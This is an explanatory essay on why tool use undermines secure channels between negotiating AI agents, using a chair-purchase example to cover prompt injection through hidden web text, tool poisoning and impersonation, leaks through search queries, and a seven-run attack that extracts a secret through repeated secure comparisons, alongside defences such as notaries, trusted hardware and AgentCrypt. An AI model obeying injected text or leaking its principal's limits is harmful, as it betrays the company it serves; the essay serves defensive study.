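# How tool use complicates secure communication between AI agents

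## What does a secure protocol between AI agents protect, and what does a tool add?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose their next action. Companies have begun to let agents deal directly with one another to request quotes, place orders and settle terms. Because the agents exchange messages over a network, they need some assurance that nobody else reads, alters or forges those messages. Cryptographers have known how to provide this for decades. But most agents also use tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. Through a tool, an outsider can influence what an agent does or obtain information it holds without reading, altering or forging any of the messages between agents.

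Suppose a company wants to buy 2,000 office chairs. Its agent (the buyer's agent) negotiates with a chair manufacturer's agent (the supplier's agent) over a channel that encrypts and signs every message. The company has told its agent to pay at most $140 a chair and to keep that limit secret. The buyer's agent has two tools: web search, for checking market prices and the supplier's reputation, and email, for reading and sending messages from the purchasing department's account. The supplier would gain from learning the limit, and a rival manufacturer outside the negotiation might too. The rival cannot get into the channel, but it can publish a web page that the buyer's agent might find in a search.

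Real deployments are moving toward agents that both use tools and communicate with other agents. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that uses a tool to read the kitchen's inventory and orders ingredients from suppliers' agents. The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists supply chains and financial services among the areas where companies already use agents that coordinate with each other, but gives no count of such systems.

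### Agents, tools and systems of agents

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, receiving their results and continuing towards a goal. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) separates agents from fixed workflows by what determines the next step. The programmer sets a workflow's steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model picks each step. Ordinary code around the model then carries out that step and feeds the result back as new text for the next round.

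A *tool* is an external program or service that an agent can call. Tools let the buyer's agent look things up and act on the world, rather than only write to the supplier. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that each added capability enlarges the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. They offer this as a principle for analysing designs and do not measure it, but the two tools in the chair purchase illustrate it fairly well.

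A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or change an environment they share. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) adds that the agents decide independently, may hold private information and can pursue competing objectives. The buyer's and supplier's agents do all of this. The paper also notes that modern agents often communicate in free-form language, whereas the parts of older distributed systems exchanged rigidly defined messages. The supplier's agent can therefore put any text into a bid, including text unrelated to chairs.

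Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), by contrast, connects an agent to its tools.

A single purchase involves both, but the supplier sees only one of them. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that A2A treats each agent as opaque to the other, so neither can see the other's tools, memory, model or plans. This makes commercial sense, since neither company wants to show the other how its agent works. But it also means that the supplier's agent cannot tell whether the buyer's agent has just been reading web pages, or whose pages they were.

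### What the channel promises

A *secure communication protocol* is a set of rules for exchanging messages that guarantees stated properties. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, lists three main ones. Confidentiality means that unintended listeners cannot read the data, so the rival manufacturer learns nothing about the bids by tapping the line. Data integrity means that the recipient gets exactly what the sender sent, so nobody can change an offer of $130 to $150 along the way. Authentication means that the party at the other end is the intended one. Confidentiality and integrity both depend on authentication, because encrypting a message does little good if an impostor decrypts it.

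A secure protocol also ensures freshness, which guards against *replay*. In a replay, an attacker records a message and sends it again later, even without being able to read it. If someone captured the buyer's signed order for 2,000 chairs and replayed it, the supplier might ship 4,000, because the signature on the second copy would also be valid. Protocols commonly prevent this by putting a unique number or a time in each message and rejecting repeats.

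All these guarantees hold against a strong attacker. Rescorla and Korver assume one who has nearly complete control of the network and can read, delete, change and forge traffic, but who has not taken over the machines at either end. They write that protection is "extraordinarily difficult" when one of the endpoints is compromised, although careful design can limit the damage. They treat endpoint security as a goal that engineers can pursue independently of channel security.

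A signed statement can still be false. If the supplier's agent signs the statement that $155 is its lowest possible price, the signature proves that the statement came from the holder of the supplier's key and that nobody has edited it, but the supplier may be bluffing. The same applies to a signed *agent card*, the document in which an A2A agent describes its identity, skills and address. Jones and Blount explain that the signature lets a client verify that nobody has changed the published description. The description may still have been inaccurate when it was published.

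Neither gap is new, and people have always been able to lie over a secure telephone line. *Security Mechanisms for the Internet*, from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, states the general lesson bluntly: "No conceivable exercise in cryptography can secure a protocol with flawed semantic assumptions." In the chair purchase, the assumption at risk is that a message from the buyer's agent expresses what the buyer wants. That assumption is usually safe with conventional purchasing software, unless someone has broken into the machine or there is a bug, but it is much less safe with an agent that reads strangers' text.

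### One tool call, step by step

Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in November 2024. Until then, developers often had to write a separate connector for each combination of application and tool. Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP in December 2025, handing it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and has since taken in A2A.

MCP is very widely used. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software development kits, with the Python and TypeScript kits each past a billion in total. These figures show the scale of use but are a poor count of users, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance issued in May, calls MCP the de facto standard and warns that its spread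 has outpaced the development of its security model.

An MCP system has a *host*, which is the application that runs the model, and one or more *servers*, which offer tools. Inside the host, a component called a client talks to each server. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out the messages. For the buyer's agent a search goes as follows:

1. The client sends the search server a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with an entry for each tool, containing a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which states formally what arguments the tool accepts.
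2. The host places these entries in the model's *context*, the body of text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The company's instructions, the $140 limit and the supplier's messages are in the same context.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments, for instance a search for "bulk office chair prices".
4. The client sends that choice to the server as a `tools/call` request, and the server acts on it.
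5. The server returns a result, which may contain text, images, audio, links or structured data. The host adds it to the context, the model reads it, and the loop goes round again.

The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them without waiting for a person to act. Failures come back by the same route as successes. If a call fails because a date is in the wrong format, for example, the specification recommends showing the error to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. Error messages are therefore also outside text that the model reads and acts on.

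The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, that clients show users the arguments before sending them, and that clients validate results before the model sees them. Because these are recommendations ("should") rather than requirements, a developer can depart from them and still claim to follow the standard. According to MCP's documentation, as quoted by the NSA, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

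Validation also offers only limited protection. A server can publish a schema for its output, and the client can check each result against it. This works well for a price, because a field that accepts only numbers can't contain a sentence. But most of what a web search returns is free text, and a text field accepts any sentence, including one that reads like an instruction.

### Instructions and data in one stream

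Suppose the rival manufacturer publishes a page comparing office chair prices. Most of the page is ordinary and even useful, but near the bottom the manufacturer has added an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any purchasing assistant to email its negotiating notes and price limit to a given address before continuing. The buyer's agent searches for chair prices, and the search tool returns the page's text, including the hidden instruction. The model then calls the email tool and sends the $140 figure to that address.

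This is *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Every message in the channel between buyer and supplier stayed secret, intact, authentic and fresh. Encrypting the connection to the search server would not have helped either, because integrity protection only guards against changes in transit, and the server faithfully delivered a page whose author had written the hostile text.

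The best short explanation of why such attacks work is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database executes it. Engineers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains.

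Language models have no equivalent separation. A model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and David C argues that nothing in this process distinguishes an instruction from a piece of data. Developers can mark the untrusted parts of the input, or train the model to give priority to its owner's instructions. Both can make an attack harder, but he regards them as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. His argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof. It also concerns only the model, so it doesn't rule out safeguards in the surrounding software.

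Tool results are meant to change an agent's behaviour, so telling the model never to let them do so wouldn't fix the problem. If the search shows that similar chairs sell for $120, the buyer's agent ought to bargain harder. The agent has to use the page as evidence without obeying it as a command. It has only its training to tell the two apart, in free text that a hostile author may have written to blur the distinction. Every tool result is therefore a possible instruction, and although most are harmless, the host can't reliably tell which ones are from their format.

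It is unclear whether the rival has compromised the buyer's agent in the sense that Rescorla and Korver ruled out. Nobody has broken into the machine, stolen a key or altered any code, and a conventional check of the computer would find nothing wrong. But the agent has followed an outsider's instructions, which an attacker can deliver through a web page. For the supplier, or anyone else relying on the channel, the effect is much the same as if the endpoint had been compromised.

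### The confused deputy

Security engineers named part of this problem, the confused deputy, long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code) kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operating system gave it permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory as the statistics, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records using its own permission, although the user had no right to change them.

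Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence on its own directory, and could not specify which one a given write should use. A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf, when they lack that authority themselves. The buyer's agent closely fits this description. The rival manufacturer has no access to the purchasing department's email account, but the agent does, and the hidden line on the web page causes the agent to use that access for the rival.

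Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with *capabilities*, each of which identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would write its statistics using its own capability and the debugging output using one supplied by the user. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. The scheme works because the compiler's code fixes on whose behalf each write is made.

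An agent has no such fixed point, because the model decides at every step what to do and why, and the injected text influences that decision. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, because they cannot count on preventing it. To judge the impact, he advises them to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Here, that means treating the rival manufacturer as if it had access to the purchasing department's mailbox.

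Hardy's idea still partly applies. If the company had given its agent an email tool that could write only to the supplier, the hidden line could have confused the model just as much, but the notes would not have reached the rival. The designer can control how far the agent's authority extends, which is separate from how easily the model is confused.

### Where a tool touches the agent

Tools add four points of contact that the channel between the agents does not protect. The first is the tool's description, which enters the agent's context before the agent calls any tool. Whoever runs the tool's server writes the description and can hide instructions in it, a form of prompt injection known as tool poisoning. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.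 The model still has to read the description to know what the tool is for.

A tool's results can include text written by people other than its maker. An honest search company may run the search server, but the text it returns can come from anyone with a website. Similarly, anyone who knows the purchasing department's email address can send text to the buyer's agent through the email tool. Vetting a tool's maker is therefore only part of deciding whether to trust its output.

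Tool calls also send information out, even when there is no attack. If the buyer's agent searches for "office chairs under $140 each", it reveals its price limit to the search company. Encryption hides the query from eavesdroppers but not from the search server, which is the intended recipient. MCP also lets a server ask for particular arguments to be sent in the headers of a web request, where intermediaries such as load balancers can read them. The MCP specification warns developers not to do this with passwords or personal data. The NSA also warns that when a host connects to several servers, a client that shares information freely can expose one server's data to the others, even though the servers have no link with one another.

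Delegated credentials are the last point of contact, and the one that lets a misled model do damage. A tool that sends email or places orders must hold proof that it may act for the company, and that proof often covers far more than the task needs. The NSA gives the example of an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users gave the server blanket access to both their private and public projects.

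Sometimes the credential is in the model's context. Since the July 2026 revision, MCP keeps no session between calls. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, therefore gives the model an identifier to pass back later. If the server does not authenticate its callers, anyone who obtains that identifier can use the basket.

The buyer's signing key is also a delegated credential. The agent's software signs whatever the model sends, so if text on a web page leads the model to accept $155 a chair, the acceptance will carry a valid signature. The supplier's agent can verify that signature but can't see what the buyer's agent read before sending it.

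## Can cryptographic protocols still protect agents that call tools?

Encryption and signatures protect messages between two agents from outsiders. Other cryptographic protocols let two parties compute something from their secrets without revealing them to each other. The buyer's and supplier's agents could use one to find out whether a deal is possible before either reveals its price. These protocols keep their guarantees when the agents use tools, but they only protect the number that an agent puts in. Tools influence how the agent chooses that number and where else the agent sends it.

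In their research agenda, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest building commitments, zero-knowledge proofs, secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption into the protocols agents use with each other. They add, in a single sentence, that it is unclear how to deploy the last two for agents that communicate in free-form language, particularly because tool use complicates security further.

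### The paper behind the claim about tools

For the part about tools, the agenda cites a paper on efficiency. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measured how often language models call tools that they do not need. They define the tool overuse rate as

O = α × β

where α is the share of questions that a model can answer correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions unaided and calls a tool on 40 of those 80, then α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the overuse rate is 40%.

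On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the rate was 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for Mistral-7B. Qian and colleagues also gave two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 problems that need no tools and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent still used tools unnecessarily 44 times, mostly its file system, and AgentGPT did so 16 times. Extra calls could also make answers worse. On MINTQA, a set of questions about new and obscure facts, Mistral-7B got about 20% right without tools and 10% right with them, while averaging more than six calls a question. To reduce overuse, Qian and colleagues trained models on worked examples that mark which steps need a tool. This cut tool use by 24% on average and raised performance by 37%.

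The problems discussed in the paper's main text are computation, time and wrong answers, and it includes no attacker, communication protocol or cryptography. At most, it suggests that an agent that calls unnecessary tools has more chances to leak something or be misled, because it sends more queries and reads more outside text than its task requires. This inference is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it, and the models are small and several generations old. The citation therefore gives the agenda's claim only weak, indirect support. I still expect the claim to hold, for reasons the chair purchase helps show.

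### What the four techniques guarantee

Suppose the buyer's limit is now $120 a chair and the supplier's minimum is $100. Both are secret, and the agents want to learn only whether the limit is at least as high as the minimum.

A *commitment* lets the buyer's agent fix its price limit of 120 now and reveal it later. The agent joins 120 to a long random number, computes a hash (a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse) and sends the hash to the supplier. To open the commitment, the agent sends both numbers, and the supplier recomputes the hash to check them. The commitment is *hiding*, because the supplier can't work out the limit from the hash, and *binding*, because the buyer can't later open it to a different limit. Without the random number, the supplier could hash every price from 1 to 500 and look for a match. The scheme assumes the hash function is sound and the random number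 stays secret until the agent opens the commitment.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, the buyer could prove that the number in its commitment is below 500. The proof should always succeed when the statement is true and the prover follows the rules (completeness), and a dishonest prover should have only a negligible chance of proving a false statement (soundness). *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of the zero-knowledge property, which requires a simulator, a program that knows the statement but not the secret and still produces proofs that no efficient test can tell from real ones. If such a program exists, real proofs don't reveal the secret. The simulator needs some advantage that a real prover lacks, such as control over the setup, because otherwise a dishonest prover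 could use it to forge proofs. These guarantees depend on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard to solve.

*Homomorphic encryption* allows computation on data that stays encrypted. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo et al., 2025) describes it as four algorithms. Three generate keys, encrypt and decrypt, as in any encryption scheme. The fourth takes an encryption of a message m and a function f, and returns an encryption of f(m) without using the secret key. The buyer's agent could encrypt its limit of 120 and send it to the supplier's agent, which would compute an encrypted answer to "is this at least 100?" and send that back for the buyer to decrypt. The supplier would never see the limit. Protocols need additional proofs, because encryption alone doesn't show that the supplier computed the agreed function or that the buyer reported the answer honestly.

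*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties compute a joint result while each learns nothing beyond that result and what follows from it. One common method splits every secret into random shares. Suppose all arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock's does at 12:

1. The buyer's agent picks a random number, 734, keeps it and sends 386 to the supplier. The two add up to 1,120, which wraps round to 120. Neither number reveals anything on its own.
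2. The supplier's agent keeps 561 and sends 539. These add up to 1,100, which wraps round to 100.
3. Each agent subtracts its share of the minimum from its share of the limit. The buyer gets 734 − 539 = 195. The supplier gets 386 − 561 = −175, which wraps round to 825.
4. The agents now hold shares of the difference, since 195 + 825 = 1,020, which wraps round to 20.

If the agents exchanged those last shares, each would learn that the difference is $20 and could deduce the other's price. Instead, they exchange further messages to compute whether the difference is negative, still using shares, and then reveal only that answer. The comparison is the laborious part of the protocol.

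The usual definition of security compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted person who privately receives each party's number and reveals only whether a deal is possible. The protocol is secure if nobody can learn or change more than they could with the trusted person. Some protocols achieve this only if everyone follows the steps, while others also tolerate cheating but need more computation or communication. They all assume that secrets don't leak from an honest party's own computer. Both sides learn the answer, so if a deal is possible, the supplier knows that the buyer would pay at least $100.

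All this works because the inputs are numbers and the agents have agreed on the function in advance. Most negotiation is less structured. The agents may also discuss delivery dates, warranties and fabric in ordinary sentences, and to compute on those sentences while keeping them secret, they would have to run a language model inside the protocol. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of trusted hardware for agents, puts the overhead of homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation at two to four orders of magnitude. At that rate, a reply that normally takes two seconds would take between about three minutes and five and a half hours. The practical alternative is for the agents to negotiate in ordinary language and call the protocol only to compare prices. The protocol is then a tool, and the model decides when to call it and what number to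 give it.

### Three ways around the protocol

The simplest failure is a leak through a search query, outside the protocol. If the buyer's agent searches for "office chair suppliers under $120" before it runs the comparison, the cryptographic guarantee still holds, because the supplier learned nothing from the protocol's messages, but the $120 figure is no longer secret. *ToolMinimize* (2026) treats a tool's operator as a separate party with its own data policies, and notes that a single request can set off between 5 and 20 tool calls. It proposes a program that intercepts each call after the model has written the arguments and before the tool runs, to remove what the tool doesn't need. In the chair example, the program could remove "under $120", since the search would work just as well without it.

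Now suppose the company lets its agent take the limit from a price feed, a service that publishes current market prices. The true figure is $120, but someone has tampered with the feed and it returns $150. The agent enters $150, and the protocol computes correctly on that input. If the supplier's minimum is $100, the answer is "yes" either way and the false figure does no harm. If the minimum is $130, the protocol reports a possible deal that the company should have refused. The damage is greater if the protocol also sets the price, say halfway between the two inputs. With a minimum of $100, the price rises from $110 to $125, which costs the company an extra $30,000 on 2,000 chairs.

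The third failure requires an agent that follows instructions in text. Suppose that the rival manufacturer wants to know the supplier's minimum, and that hidden text on its web page tells the buyer's agent to run the comparison several times with particular inputs and email the answers. If the minimum is a whole number from 0 to 127, seven runs are enough:

| Run | Buyer's input | Is the minimum at or below it? | Values still possible |
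|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | No | 64 to 127 |
| 2 | 95 | No | 96 to 127 |
| 3 | 111 | Yes | 96 to 111 |
| 4 | 103 | Yes | 96 to 103 |
| 5 | 99 | No | 100 to 103 |
| 6 | 101 | Yes | 100 to 101 |
| 7 | 100 | Yes | 100 |

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so n runs can distinguish at most 2ⁿ values, or 128 values for seven runs. Every run is secure by the definition above, and the supplier's only mistake is agreeing to repeat the comparison. The supplier could also use this method against the buyer by varying its own input while the buyer's agent kept entering 120, perhaps because the agent believed a message saying that the previous run had failed.

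This attack has a fairly good remedy. Ordinary software around the model can allow one comparison per supplier and refuse any more. Alternatively, both agents can commit to their numbers at the start and, on each run, give a zero-knowledge proof that their input matches the commitment. Repeating the comparison then gives the same answer and reveals nothing new. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest commitments for revealing information in stages, but find it unclear how to apply them to free-form conversation. Commitments are easy to apply to a single number, as long as an agent can't escape its commitment by opening a new negotiation. But a commitment doesn't protect against the false price feed, because the agent would commit to 150.

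### Was this ever cryptography's job?

A cryptographer could fairly object that none of these is a failure of cryptography. In the sealed-envelope picture, each party may write any number, and the definition of security allows for that. No protocol could check the buyer's "true" limit, which exists only as an instruction from the company to its agent. Bad inputs also long predate language models. A purchasing manager can believe a forged price list, and a conventional program will use the wrong price if its feed has been tampered with.

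I think this objection holds for the leak and the false feed, which are old problems, but it holds less well for the repeated runs. A conventional program that reads a number from a feed can only end up with a wrong number. An attacker would have to change the program's code to make it run the comparison seven times with chosen inputs and email the results. Text on a web page may be enough to make an agent do this, because the agent reads the text before deciding what to enter, how often to run the protocol and whom to tell.

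Agents also fit awkwardly into the definitions, which divide parties into honest and corrupted ones and guarantee secrecy only to the honest. An agent that follows a rival's hidden instructions behaves like a corrupted party, although nobody has broken into its machine. If we count it as corrupted, the theorem still holds but doesn't protect the buyer. Forough and colleagues make a related point about agents' permissions, which exist partly as natural language in the model's context: "The attack surface is the meaning of data, not its origin or format."

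The objection is right about the theorems, but the buyer is no safer, because the theorems assume an honest party and an agent that reads strangers' text may not behave like one. Researchers have tried to reduce this risk by proving where a tool's answer came from, protecting the systems around the tool, and encrypting data before the agent can misuse it.

### Proving where a price came from

A protocol could guard against a false price feed by requiring the agent to prove that a price came from a particular website. An ordinary encrypted web session can't prove this to a third party. The client and the server share the session's keys, so a dishonest client could have written the server's reply itself.

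Grigor and colleagues get around this with a *notary*, using an existing system called TLSNotary. The client and the notary use secure multi-party computation to jointly run the client's side of the encrypted connection, so neither can complete the session alone. Only the client sees the contents. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the client can then reveal chosen parts, such as the price, while hiding others, such as its password for the service. The website doesn't have to change anything. This is a working use of secure multi-party computation around an agent's tool calls. It avoids the free-form problem because the computation is always the same, setting up and running a web connection.

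*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a related design, in which the agent proves in zero knowledge that certain fields appeared in a server's response, without revealing the rest of the response or the session keys. The agent knows those keys, so such a design still needs something to stop it from inventing the response, as the notary does in Grigor and colleagues' system.

VET, a system by Grigor and colleagues, mainly defends against the *host*, the company that runs the agent's software and could swap the model, change its inputs or forge its outputs. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the type of proof each requires. A verifier can then check that an output came from a run of that model with those tools. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined proof is sound if every component's proof is sound, but only against attackers that all the components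 can withstand. A tool with a weak proof therefore weakens the combined proof.

The notary makes calls slower, and more so as a conversation gets longer, because the agent sends the whole history to the model each time. Grigor and colleagues measured calls to several commercial models, and compared the notary with a cheaper option, a proxy on trusted hardware that relays the call and vouches for the reply:

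| Model | Direct call | Hardware proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

They put the notary's overhead at typically less than threefold, which is about right for short exchanges but too low for long ones with a fast model. The delay depends mostly on the length of the transcript, so larger models shouldn't increase it much. By contrast, a zero-knowledge proof that a model computed its output correctly is still far from practical for large models. In their comparison, such a proof took about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, a network with only 61,000 parameters.

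Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent with an attested price feed. It fetched public market data through the hardware proxy and used the notary for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, because those calls contained secrets. An authenticated trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average, which a company buying chairs could easily tolerate. Using the proxy for everything reduced the average to 4.2 seconds.

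The proof shows that a named service sent a particular reply. It assumes that the service behaves correctly, so if a price feed publishes $150 when the market price is $120, the proof will still be valid. VET also doesn't guarantee freshness, so a dishonest host could present an old but genuine price. And if hidden text on a web page persuades the agent to accept $150, the proof will still verify, because the agent ran its declared model with its declared tools. The proof may contain the page that misled the agent, which would help an investigator afterwards but wouldn't stop the purchase.

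### Trusted hardware around the agent and its tools

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the company that owns the machine. Through *remote attestation*, the processor signs a statement of which code is running inside, so that a distant party can check it before sending secrets. In the chair purchase, both agents could send their prices to a small attested program that compares them and returns only "yes" or "no". The program would replace the trusted person with the envelopes and need much less overhead than secure multi-party computation, but the agents would have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

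Protected hardware adds little overhead, even for language models. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which protected graphics processors lost 4 to 8% of their throughput. When Grigor and colleagues moved their notary into protected hardware, a session of 32 rounds took 152 seconds instead of 136.

Most of the evidence is about protecting single calls to a model rather than agents that use tools. Forough and colleagues compare seven systems and credit only two, Omega and AttestMCP, with fully protecting tool calls against tampering by whoever runs the infrastructure. Omega runs the agent in protected hardware and checks each tool call against a written policy before allowing it. AttestMCP adds attestation and message authentication to MCP. None of the seven fully ensures that messages and attestations are fresh, or fully prevents *side channels*, which leak secrets through timing or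 memory access patterns, for example. Even when the contents stay hidden, whoever runs the machine may see which tool an agent called and how often. Repeated calls to a price comparison tool, for instance, could suggest that the user plans to buy something.

Faster designs can also be less secure. Some protect only part of a model and run the rest on ordinary processors. Forough and colleagues report a 2026 attack on a shortcut that such designs use. The attack recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes.

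*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) takes a lighter approach, as an extension to MCP. A tool server publishes an attestation document, which the host checks before admitting the server. Admission doesn't authorise all of the server's tools. The host should keep a list of permitted tools for each server, and must block calls to any other tool before they go out over the network. The paper reports 48 tests of these rules. It also says that today's public MCP servers don't publish attestation documents, so hosts have to rely on locally signed substitutes.

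These systems can verify which code is running and which server is answering, but not whether the answer is harmless. Forough and colleagues state that the hardware keeps an agent's secrets from the machine's operator, but an agent compromised by prompt injection can still send them out through its own tool calls. An attested search server would still deliver the rival's page with its hidden text, and attested hardware would still run the agent as it followed the hidden instructions.

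### Encrypting data before the agent can misuse it

AgentCrypt, by Karthikeyan and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, assumes that the agent will sometimes do the wrong thing. It puts deterministic software between the agent and the outside world and gives that software control of the encryption. In the basic version, every database cell has a policy that lists who may read it, and the tool that fetches a cell encrypts it for those readers before the agent receives it. If someone asks for Aron's salary on behalf of Aron's manager, and the agent fetches Aaron's by mistake, Aron's manager can't read the number because only Aaron's manager can decrypt it.

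A more advanced version lets the agent see the data and compute with them. The software tracks every item that has entered the agent's context and encrypts the result so that only someone entitled to read all of those items can decrypt it. This blocks some subtle leaks. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's, and she asks for her own if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. She is entitled to see either salary, but which one she gets would tell her whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. Because the result depends on Charlie's salary, the software encrypts it so that she can't decrypt it.

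The security proof suits language models unusually well. In the proof, the attacker is allowed to choose the randomness that the model uses to pick its words, and so can in effect select the model's worst possible outputs. The guarantee depends only on the surrounding software, which the attacker can't influence, so there is no need to decide whether a misled agent is honest or corrupted.

Karthikeyan and colleagues report results for 914 scenarios, including prompt injections adapted from earlier tests and from real incidents. Privacy held in all of them, and the agents did the task correctly in 84%. Perfect privacy is expected if the software works as designed, so that result is best read as a check of the implementation. The correctness figure slightly overstates the agents' performance, because the total appears to count one set of 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each type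 of error. In the remaining 338 scenarios, which the paper lists as intentional attacks, correctness averages about 63%. The agents failed in all 12 scenarios based on real data thefts, but the unauthorised recipients still couldn't read the data.

AgentCrypt usually encrypts only the results, which avoids the heavy computation that homomorphic encryption requires. Homomorphic encryption is an option for data that the agent must never see. Sorting 50 homomorphically encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds on a machine with four virtual processors. A single price comparison needs far less work, so the delay would probably be tolerable for the chair purchase.

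The guarantee covers only the secrecy of data that someone has labelled correctly beforehand. It doesn't ensure that the data is true, so a false price feed would work as well as before. It also doesn't cover what people can infer from a result they are allowed to read. Karthikeyan and colleagues point out that a decrypted output necessarily reveals the value of the function, which the seven price comparisons exploit. Strict enforcement can also interfere with using tools. If the buyer's limit has entered the agent's context, the agent's next web search would have to be encrypted too, and a search engine can't process an encrypted query.

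These tests are the closest to the price example, but they differ from it. In AgentCrypt's scenarios, the secrets are mostly in databases or documents, and trusted software decides who may read the output. There seems to be no published experiment in which two tool-using agents with opposing interests run a secure multi-party computation while one of them reads hostile text. Such an experiment could use the price comparison unchanged and count how often the text changed an agent's input, how many extra runs the agent started or accepted, and how much of the other side's secret leaked. So far, the seven-run attack has only been deduced from how the protocols and agents work, and its success rate against a real agent is unknown.

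## How can a tool mislead the agent that connects to it?

So far, the rival manufacturer has had to plant its text on a web page and hope that an honest search tool returns it. The rival has much more control if it runs a tool itself, because it writes the tool's name and description, decides which arguments it takes, composes the results and supplies the code that runs when the agent calls it.

Suppose the company starts considering foreign bids, and an employee gives the buyer's agent a free currency converter from a public directory. The employee tests a few conversions and gets correct answers, but doesn't know that the rival published the tool. The rival can attack the agent at several points, from installation to the results of each call, without tampering with the encrypted channel to the supplier.

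### Getting installed and chosen

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a malicious tool to succeed: a user installs it, the agent selects it for a task, and its code does something harmful. Public directories make it easier to get users to install such a tool. One directory, mcp.so, had more than 20,000 tools about a year after its launch. A tool that runs on the user's computer has the same access to files there as the agent, and those files may include passwords and the agent's notes from earlier tasks.

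But such a tool usually can't access the conversation unless the agent passes it as an argument, so the rival may need to influence the model to learn the $140 limit. It can do this through the tool's description. The model reads the description of every connected tool, so a hostile description can cause harm even if the tool's code is harmless and the agent never calls the tool. Hu and colleagues' conditions fit attacks through code, but an attack through the description requires only the first condition.

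An attacker who wants the agent to call a malicious tool can make it imitate one the agent already uses. The attacker might copy the real tool's name and add a version number, or copy its description and add a claim that this tool is the best available. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested both methods on ten models that also had the real tool. Agents that called the imitation received a false error message containing a harmful instruction. On average, agents called the imitation and followed the instruction in 15% of trials with the imitated name and 30% with the added claim. They probably chose the wrong tool more often than that, since some would have called it and then ignored the instruction.

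### Which server gets the call?

Imitation is possible partly because MCP doesn't tie a tool's identity to its provider. With *identity binding*, each tool would carry proof of who runs it, such as a signature that the host checks before every call. Without it, two servers can offer tools with the same name, and the host needs its own rule for choosing between them. Encryption doesn't help, because it only makes the host's connection to its chosen server private.

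Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) tested this gap experimentally in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*. They connected one client to two servers, one belonging to an approved payment provider and the other to an attacker. Both servers offered a payment tool with the same name, and the attacker's version returned a convincing approval message. They ran the same payment task 100 times under each of several conditions and counted how many calls reached the attacker.

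When the client took the first match on its list, all 100 calls went to whichever server came first. The same happened when file names in a registry folder determined the order. When the client instead scored each description against the task, all 100 calls went to the attacker if only its description contained signs of trustworthiness, and none did if only the approved provider's description had them. When the attacker copied the approved provider's description exactly and the client broke the tie at random, 52 of the 100 calls went to the attacker.

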